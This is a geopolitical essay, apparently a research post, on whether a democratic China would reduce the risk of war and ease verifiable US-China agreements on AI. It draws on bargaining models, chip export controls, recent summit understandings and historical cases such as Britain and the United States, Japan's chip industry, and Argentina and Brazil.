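| Share of the value that war destroys | Rise in the rival's chance of winning above which war pays |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5 points |
| 10% | 11 points |
| 20% | 25 points |
| 33% | 50 points |
| 50% | 100 points |

A rival that starts with even odds of winning a war can improve them by at most 50 percentage points, so a state would not benefit from attacking it if war would destroy more than a third of what the two are fighting over. A nuclear war would destroy far more than that, but Katzke and Futerman think a government might expect a cyberattack or a conventional strike on data centres to stay limited.

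The speed of a power shift also matters, because a country that grows stronger over decades has many years to compensate a worried neighbour, while a sudden breakthrough leaves almost no time. Rendall and colleagues think a preventive war over AI would be most likely if one side could see that the other's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves.

Powell's condition does not depend on the form of government. AI that can disable air defences works equally well for a democracy and a one-party state. Democracy could still matter indirectly, by leaving the two countries with less to fight about. Suppose war would still destroy 20 points, but democracy settled half of the disputes, leaving only 50 of the original 100 points at stake. War would then destroy 40% of the remaining value, and no shift in power from even odds would be large enough to justify it. But the polls on Taiwan suggest that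 democracy would not settle the most dangerous dispute.

The model also assumes that the stronger state takes everything it can get, and an elected government might take less. But the weakening state would have to trust every government that Chinese voters might elect later. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* describes an extreme case of this problem, in which one country has such a decisive lead that no other country could punish it for breaking an earlier agreement. The essay puts the chance that the first country to build superintelligence alone would gain such a lead at more than 50%. That estimate is a guess, but a frightened government might share it.

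Historical evidence on whether democracies fight preventive wars is mixed. The political scientist Randall Schweller argued in 1992 that declining democracies do not, and that they accommodate rising powers that are also democracies. Several attacks count against the first claim. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over suspected weapons programmes, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Schweller may still be right about how democracies treat each other, since neither Iraq nor Iran was a democracy at the time. But Iraq and Iran were also much weaker than their attackers and had no nuclear weapons, which may explain the attacks better.

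Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that anyone would start a war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, sabotage might not work, and a nuclear-armed rival could retaliate for an attack on its data centres. But they also point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that leaders might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. None of these arguments depends much on whether the rival is a democracy.

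### Britain's retreat from the Americas

Around 1900 Britain let the United States, another democracy, overtake it without a war. In 1895 President Grover Cleveland demanded that Britain submit a border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana to arbitration, and hinted at war if it refused. Britain agreed. In 1901 it gave up its right to share control of a canal across Central America, and in 1903 the British member of a tribunal sided with the Americans over Canada's border with Alaska. The Royal Navy also cut back its presence in American waters.

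Friedberg thinks the United States could come to accept a democratic China as the leading power in East Asia, much as Britain accepted American dominance in the Western Hemisphere. International Policy Digest uses the same history to argue the opposite, since the United States worked hard to push Britain out even though Britain was a democracy. Both readings are fair, because shared democracy may have helped Britain to give way but did not stop the United States from pushing.

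Scholars also dispute why Britain gave way. John Owen argued that many people in Britain saw the United States as a fellow liberal country and thought a war with it would be absurd. Christopher Layne replied that Britain could not risk making another enemy. It faced France and Russia in 1895, and soon afterwards a war in South Africa and a growing German fleet. Canada was almost impossible to defend, Britain depended on American food and cotton, and many people in both countries believed in a common "Anglo-Saxon" race. The German fleet cannot explain the first concession, because Germany did not begin its major naval programme until 1898, but the other explanations are harder to rule out.

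The stakes were also lower than they might be with AI. Britain gave up its leading position across the Atlantic but kept control of the seas around its own islands, and American power grew over decades. A country that lost the race for advanced AI might not be safe at home, and the balance of power could shift within months. The British case shows that one democracy can give up a region to another, so it is a better guide to rivalry in East Asia than to a race for superintelligence.

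### Chips and Japan in the 1980s

In the 1980s, many American officials saw Japan's success in advanced technology as a threat to national security, even though Japan was a democracy. In the first half of the decade, Japanese companies took over most of the market for memory chips, and most American makers, including Intel, stopped producing them. This worried the officials because the armed forces depended on chips.

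In 1986 the United States pressed Japan into an agreement to stop selling chips below cost and to open its market to foreign chipmakers. The next year President Reagan decided Japan was breaking the agreement and put 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods. Fujitsu withdrew its offer to buy the American chipmaker Fairchild after the administration objected, although Fairchild already belonged to a French-run company. The Pentagon began paying about half the costs of Sematech, a research consortium of American chipmakers. After a Toshiba subsidiary sold the Soviet Union machines that could make submarine propellers quieter, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol.

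Democracy did not protect Japan from tariffs, blocked investments or public anger. The United States used many of the same economic measures against Japan that it later used against China. But nobody proposed bombing Japanese chip factories, and the two countries' armed forces kept working together.

The alliance explains much of this restraint. Japan had American troops on its soil, no nuclear weapons and a shared enemy in the Soviet Union. It gave way on trade partly because it relied on the United States for its defence, which a democratic China would not do. Americans also never had to decide whether they could accept second place, because Japan's economy stagnated in the 1990s while American companies grew rich on processors and software.

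### Realists and their critics

Realists, the scholars who explain world politics mainly by the balance of power, expect a democratic China to remain a rival. In *The Rise of China Will Not Be Peaceful at All*, Mearsheimer (2005) assumes that no authority stands above states, that every great power has some ability to attack, and that no state can be sure what others will want in future. He concludes that a state is safest if it becomes the strongest in its region and keeps outsiders away, as the United States did in the Americas. He therefore expects China to try to dominate Asia "whether it remains authoritarian or becomes democratic".

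Elbridge Colby (2020), in *The Ideology Delusion*, also argues that the competition with China is not about ideology, though he acknowledges that many people in both American parties believe it is. His view matters because he became the Pentagon's head of policy in 2025. If officials like him are planning against Chinese power rather than communism, a democratic China would give them little reason to stop.

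Friedberg traces much of China's behaviour to the Chinese Communist Party's fear of losing power. In his account, the party wants to dominate China's neighbours partly to impress its own citizens, and it feels threatened by democracies on its borders. He expects that a strong democratic China would still seek a leading role in Asia, perhaps with an effective veto over developments it disliked. But he thinks it would be less fearful and would gain less at home from humiliating others.

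Mearsheimer and Friedberg therefore both expect a democratic China to want more influence, but they disagree about whether Americans could feel safe beside it. Friedberg thinks American planners would worry much less about a surprise attack, because democracies find it harder to prepare one in secret. His argument challenges Mearsheimer's assumption that states cannot read each other's intentions. A realist could reply that openness shows what today's government wants but not what the next one will want, and that this uncertainty matters a great deal if a lead in AI would last.

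Mearsheimer predicted that India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Vietnam and Russia would join the United States to contain China, and the record so far helps somewhat in judging the dispute. Japan and India have moved closer to Washington. Russia has moved closer to Beijing, although it shares a long border with China and has more to fear from Chinese power than most countries, so fear of a strong neighbour is evidently not the only thing that determines which side a state takes. Friedberg's account fits Russia better, since Moscow and Beijing both dislike American support for democracy, but Russia's break with the West over Ukraine may matter more.

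The realists' case is strongest if winning the AI race would give one country a decisive and permanent advantage, because the loser would then be at the winner's mercy, even if the winner was friendly. Friedberg's case is stronger if AI gives only temporary advantages, because the two countries would have to keep dealing with each other and each would have reason to care how the other was governed.

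### The danger of winning

Katzke and Futerman argue that an American victory over China in the race for superintelligence might destroy democracy, although the case for beating China usually assumes that victory would preserve it. If superintelligence could overpower foreign armies, the few people who controlled it could also overpower everyone else in their own country, which would make a coup much easier. A race increases this risk because it encourages governments to build the system quickly and in secret, before a legislature or the public can set limits on its use.

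This argument accepts the racers' assumption that superintelligence would be decisive. If AI spread gradually through many companies and agencies, nobody would gain so much power, but the country would also have less reason to race. Some people might still rather risk an American despot, whom American institutions could perhaps restrain, than accept the certainty of a foreign one.

Americans who took the danger at home seriously would have less reason to rush, whoever governed China. Suppose, in the earlier example, that an American victory had a one in five chance of ending in a dictatorship as bad as a disaster. A safe American success would then be worth 0.8 instead of 1, and cutting corners against a careful rival would make sense only if *e* were above 0.48 instead of 0.35.

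The same danger limits how much a Chinese democracy could reassure anyone. If China won the race, a general, a president or the head of a company might use that victory to end a democracy only a few years old. American planners would therefore have to fear the government China might have after winning, and they could learn little about it from the constitution China had before.

Abiri identifies a more immediate harm from racing. Companies and politicians use the contest with China to argue against safety rules, though any lead gained by dropping them may last only months. This argument would be somewhat less persuasive if the CCP fell, but an American company could still warn that regulation would let Chinese competitors win, as chipmakers once warned about Japan. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, so American policy meant to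 win a race might start one.

### Which chip controls would survive a change of regime

A new Chinese government would notice American limits on chip exports before any other part of the race. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them, citing mainly China's military modernisation and human rights abuses. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Democracy in China would weaken the human rights argument for the limits, but not the argument for keeping a lead.

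Washington has since tightened and loosened the controls considerably for commercial and strategic reasons, without any political change in Beijing. It tightened them in 2023 and 2024. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. Officials then tightened control over remote use. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 and requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, wherever those data centres are.

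The forecasts in this table are judgements, and they assume that a Chinese democracy lasts and stops the worst repression.

| Measure | Main purpose | After democratisation |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklisting of companies that supply surveillance in Xinjiang | To oppose repression | Likely to end first |
| Limits on AI chips and remote computing | To slow the PLA and keep a lead | Likely to ease gradually, with licences for civilian buyers |
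| Limits on chipmaking machines | To keep China from making the best chips itself | Likely to last longest |
| Tariffs and subsidies for American factories | To protect jobs and reduce dependence on imports | Little change |

The limits on chipmaking machines would probably last longest because lifting them would be the hardest to undo. If relations soured, Washington could stop selling chips, but China would keep any ability it had gained to make its own.

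Russia's experience suggests that controls would ease unevenly. The Western committee that had restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc closed in 1994, and Russia joined the body that replaced it. But an American law of 1974, which denied normal trade terms to communist countries that stopped their citizens from emigrating, applied to Russia until 2012. By then Russians had been free to leave for about twenty years, and their democracy had failed.

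Delay in easing chip controls could do harm in China. A new government would want an early sign that the United States had opposed the party and not the country, and cheaper access to chips would be an obvious one. If Washington refused, nationalists could tell voters that Americans had always wanted to keep China weak. They could also cite the commitment problem to argue for haste, since controls that widened the American lead would reduce China's bargaining power every year.

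## Whether a democratic China would make AI agreements easier to keep

The United States and China have reached several brief understandings on AI without any political change in Beijing, but neither government can check that the other is keeping them. Democracy in China could make its compliance easier to check, because outsiders can learn more about a country with a free press and independent courts.

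### What the two governments have agreed

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on November 16, 2024, and agreed on the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary echoed this wording. In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan said the two countries had never said this before. The statement covers only the final decision, so a president could still order a launch because an AI system had wrongly detected incoming missiles.

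Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026 produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, and its fact sheet does not define an incident. The official Chinese list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls it AI and adds that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. A channel also works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

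In Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, Trump and Xi reached the understanding that bears most directly on war. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He is the only source for this in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi's call to keep AI under human control but does not mention military AI. At the same talks, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

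Neither side has explained how the Shenzhen understanding will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Without a published text, each government can define "major" and "involved" as it likes. It could count an officer as involved even if he approves a hundred targets an hour without checking any of them, and it could decide that sinking one patrol boat is not a major operation.

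Washington and Beijing also lack a way to verify each other's AI commitments. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) reported that Dario Amodei urged the UN Security Council in September to start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's commitments and finally add a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have instead started with alerts, the last step in Amodei's sequence.

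### Why limits on AI are hard to check

Analysts can count missile silos in satellite images, but the images cannot show whether a person approved a drone's attack. Even an inspector who had read the drone's software could not be sure a week later how it chooses targets, because an update could have changed that.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that a technology is harder to control if its military uses are hard to tell from its civilian ones, and if it is widely used in both the armed forces and the wider economy. Both are true of AI. The same chips can train a chatbot or a war-planning system, so inspectors would have to look closely, which in a commercial data centre would also expose company secrets.

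Very large training projects are easier to find, because they need thousands of advanced chips and a lot of electricity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six ways to check rules on such projects. Three use security features in the chips or monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Some of the devices do not exist yet. The devices would also have to withstand a determined opponent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to cheat without being detected.

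Better inspection can create a danger of its own. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that a deal needs enough openness to prove compliance but not so much that it helps the other side attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping a deal is worth 30 points more to a state than having no deal. A year of secret work costs 3 points and has a one in ten chance of success, which would leave the state 150 points better off than having no deal. If the other side discovers the work first, the deal ends. With a yearly chance of discovery of *q*, cheating is worth

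0.1 × 150 + 0.9 × (1 − *q*) × 30 − 3 = 39 − 27*q*.

Honesty is worth 30 points to the state, so it will keep the deal only if *q* is at least one in three. Inspections might raise *q* that far. But inspectors who can find a hidden data centre can also give its location to their own air force. If their reports raised the value of an attack from 20 points to 45, and the deal were worth only 40 to their government, it would do better to attack. No deal would then be possible, even though both states would prefer one to an arms race.

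Coe and Vaynman think this explains why Iraq obstructed inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War. In their account, Saddam Hussein's government feared that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow it, and was not hiding weapons. Democracies face the same trade-off. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that France wanted because they might have exposed British weakness. The great powers were more successful at limiting battleships, which spies could count.

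### Evidence without inspectors

Journalists, courts, legislators and whistleblowers can make secret AI projects more likely to be discovered without foreign inspectors entering military bases. Suppose a secret project employs 1,000 people, each with a one in 10,000 chance of exposing it each year. The annual chance of exposure is about 10%. If legal protection and a free press raised each person's chance to one in 1,000, the project's chance of exposure would rise to 63%, well above the one in three that the invented deal needs. At that higher rate, a team of 50 would still face a chance of only about 5%. Openness is therefore much more likely to reveal a large secret training project than a small change to a drone's software.

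The court's ruling in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon put on the public record which military uses of Claude the company had allowed, so any analyst in Beijing can read it. If Chinese courts heard similar cases in public, the US government would learn things that it now needs spies to find out.

An elected Chinese government might also admit more inspectors. CCP leaders, like Saddam, have a reason to keep inspectors out because they suspect the United States wants to remove them from power. Politicians who expect to lose office through an election have less reason to fear this, though they would still worry about helping an enemy target their data centres.

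Even so, democracies have kept large secrets. More than 100,000 people worked on the American atomic bomb during the Second World War, yet Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. By then, Soviet spies had known about the project for years. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that American agencies had secretly built a small germ factory and a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials called the work defensive, but some specialists thought the model bomb broke the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons.

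The Soviet Union did far worse under the same treaty, which has no inspections. It employed tens of thousands of people on germ weapons, and Western governments did not grasp the scale of the work until a senior scientist defected in 1989. Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, but the army's laboratories stayed closed to outsiders. An elected president of China could have the same trouble with the PLA.

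Cheaper monitoring could make a pause in AI development last longer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which both countries keep acquiring chips. The more chips a cheater has, the faster it can catch up, so the other side has less and less time to respond. In the main example, the agreement holds for nearly 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to almost 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Openness in China might lower the cost, but 32 months is far short of the five-year pause that the group behind *AI 2027* has proposed.

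Democracy could also shorten the catch-up time in Gan's model. If Washington relaxed its chip controls for a democratic China, China might soon have as much computing power as the United States. In the model, a country that is six months behind but has equal computing power catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan's figures are illustrative and count only the money spent on monitoring, not the risk that inspections help an attacker.

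Engineers may be able to build chips that prove their owner has kept to a limit without revealing anything else. If they do, one-party China could accept checks that it would refuse today, and democracy would make less difference.

### What democracy would cost

A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the US Senate. Senators rejected a ban on nuclear tests in 1999, three years after President Clinton signed it, and never voted on the SALT II missile treaty of 1979. An elected Chinese parliament might be another obstacle. If each legislature had an independent 60% chance of approving a deal, the chance of both approving it would be only 36%. Chinese nationalists could easily compare American inspectors in Chinese data centres to the foreign powers that, according to their schoolbooks, humiliated China.

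Legislatures can also weaken the agreements they approve. When Congress wrote the ban on chemical weapons into American law in 1998, it let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. AI companies would probably lobby for the same exception.

New governments sometimes withdraw from agreements their predecessors made. George W. Bush took the United States out of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, and Trump left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018. But elections can also preserve agreements. Soon after taking office, Biden extended New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, for five years, as CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* recounts. Two years later Russia, still under the same president, suspended its part in the treaty's transparency measures, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future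 of Nuclear Arms Control*.

An occasional paper from NIPP (2026), an American research institute, argues that the United States is too loyal to agreements and keeps observing them long after its opponents have stopped, because officials want to protect the negotiations. If other democracies behave the same way, a democratic China would be a safer partner than the CCP, though perhaps also slower to admit that a deal had failed.

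### Whether democracies keep their promises

Most of the research on this question is about alliances. Kurt Taylor Gaubatz found in 1996 that alliances between democracies lasted longer than others, and Brett Ashley Leeds found in 2003 that democracies were less likely to break their alliance promises when war came. But Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch concluded in 2004 that democracies were less likely to fight beside their allies, and attributed this to shifting majorities at home.

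Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel helped settle part of the dispute in 2009 by studying what happens to alliances when leaders change. They found that an autocracy was more likely to break an alliance after a new leader came to power with the support of different groups, while such changes made much less difference in democracies. On this evidence, an agreement with Xi may be at greater risk when he leaves power than an agreement with an established Chinese democracy would be after an election.

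Strong courts may do more than elections to make a government keep its agreements. Beth Simmons studied governments that had promised not to restrict international payments, and reported in 2000 that countries with a strong rule of law were more likely to comply. After she accounted for the rule of law, more democratic countries complied no better and perhaps somewhat worse. A China with elections but weak courts might therefore be no more reliable than it is now.

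None of these studies is about secret weapons. Everyone can see whether a government sends troops to help an ally, but voters may never learn that it broke an AI agreement. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom also warned in 1996 that governments mostly sign agreements that require little of them, so a good record of compliance can mean that the promises were easy to keep. AI agreements with China would probably be modestly easier to keep if it were an established democracy with independent courts, but little or no easier if it were a new democracy.

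### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil opened their secret nuclear work to each other while both were becoming democracies. In the 1970s their military governments refused to join the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and by the end of the decade both had begun secret work on enriching uranium, which can be used in reactors or bombs.

| Date | Step | Who governed |
|---|---|---|
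| May 1980 | Agreement on nuclear cooperation, without inspections | Military rulers in both countries |
| November 1985 | Joint declaration on peaceful nuclear policy | An elected president in Argentina; a civilian whom voters had not directly elected in Brazil |
| July 1987 and April 1988 | Each president visits the other country's enrichment plant | The same |
| November 1990 | Promise of a joint system for accounting and inspection | Elected presidents in both |
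| July 1991 | Treaty creating ABACC, a joint inspection agency | The same |
| December 1991 | Agreement that adds international inspectors | The same |

Argentina and Brazil began their rapprochement under military rule. In October 1979 they and Paraguay settled a long quarrel over dams on the Paraná river, which had been the main dispute between Argentina and Brazil. Brazil then sympathised with Argentina during the Falklands War.

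Democracy changed how both countries handled their nuclear programmes. President Alfonsín put a civilian in charge of Argentina's nuclear commission, which naval officers had run. In August 1986 the Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo reported deep shafts at an air force site in the Amazon, apparently for a nuclear test. Brazil had no foreign inspectors who could have found them. President Fernando Collor closed the site in a public ceremony in 1990. In Argentina, the policy also survived a change of party in 1989, when Carlos Menem succeeded Alfonsín.

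But six years passed between the end of military rule in Brazil and the inspection treaty, so democracy was probably not the only cause. The political scientist Etel Solingen argued in 1994 that economic policy mattered more. Presidents Menem of Argentina and Collor of Brazil wanted foreign trade and investment, which their countries' ambiguous nuclear programmes hindered. Their civilian predecessors had been less interested in opening the economy. Her account fits the timing better than democracy alone does. Democracy did not start the rapprochement, but it probably deepened it and helped it last.

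The case of Argentina and Brazil is also easier than that of the United States and China. Neither Argentina nor Brazil had a bomb, and neither expected the other to gain a decisive and permanent advantage, so the commitment problem was mild. The two countries also inspect each other's sites, so a similar AI agency would put Chinese inspectors in American data centres. Democracy has not ended the conflict between openness and secrecy either. In 2004 Brazil refused to give international inspectors a full view of its new centrifuges, saying it had to protect its technology.

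### Arms control with an autocracy

The United States reached its most important arms agreements with the Soviet Union, a one-party state. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) identifies three aims governments pursue in such talks: fewer weapons, a more stable balance and an advantage over the other side. The Nixon administration pursued all three in the 1972 treaty on missile defences. An autocracy can share these aims, and each side could check compliance with the treaty by satellite, without relying on the other's press.

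The Soviet Union mostly kept to limits that satellites or inspectors could check, but it broke the biological weapons treaty on a huge scale. The Shenzhen understanding has no more verification than that treaty. Coe and Vaynman found that most Cold War agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor alone, and that the superpowers accepted inspections only in the rare cases when they seemed unlikely to reveal too much.

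Political upheaval in China may make inspections possible before the country becomes democratic. Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that governments are more willing to make them when a rival's politics become unpredictable. A government that is sure its rival will cheat will not sign, but one that is unsure may take the risk if it can monitor the rival closely. In an invented example, a state gains 10 points from a deal if its rival complies and loses 20 if the rival cheats. Intrusive monitoring cuts the loss from cheating to 5 but takes away 2 points in either case. If the rival is certain to cheat, the state loses 7 points even with monitoring. If the rival is equally likely to comply or cheat, the state loses 5 points on average without monitoring and gains half a point with it.

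| Chance that the rival complies | Value of a deal with little monitoring | Value of a deal with intrusive monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −17 | −5.5 |
| 50% | −5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 7 | 6.5 |

Vaynman's leading example is the INF Treaty of December 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles. Reagan's advisers were arguing about whether Gorbachev's new team really meant to cooperate, while Gorbachev's advisers were studying Reagan's falling popularity and his party's defeat in the 1986 midterm elections. The treaty let each country station inspectors at the gates of a missile factory in the other, though Gorbachev had not been elected in a competitive vote.

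By this reasoning, a Chinese transition could make Washington willing to try an AI agreement years before China was an established democracy. A struggle over Xi's succession might do the same without any democratisation. But it would be hard to find a leader in Beijing who could promise inspectors access to the PLA's computers and stay in power long enough to provide it. The INF Treaty survived the Soviet collapse and the failure of Russia's democracy, but in 2019 the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.
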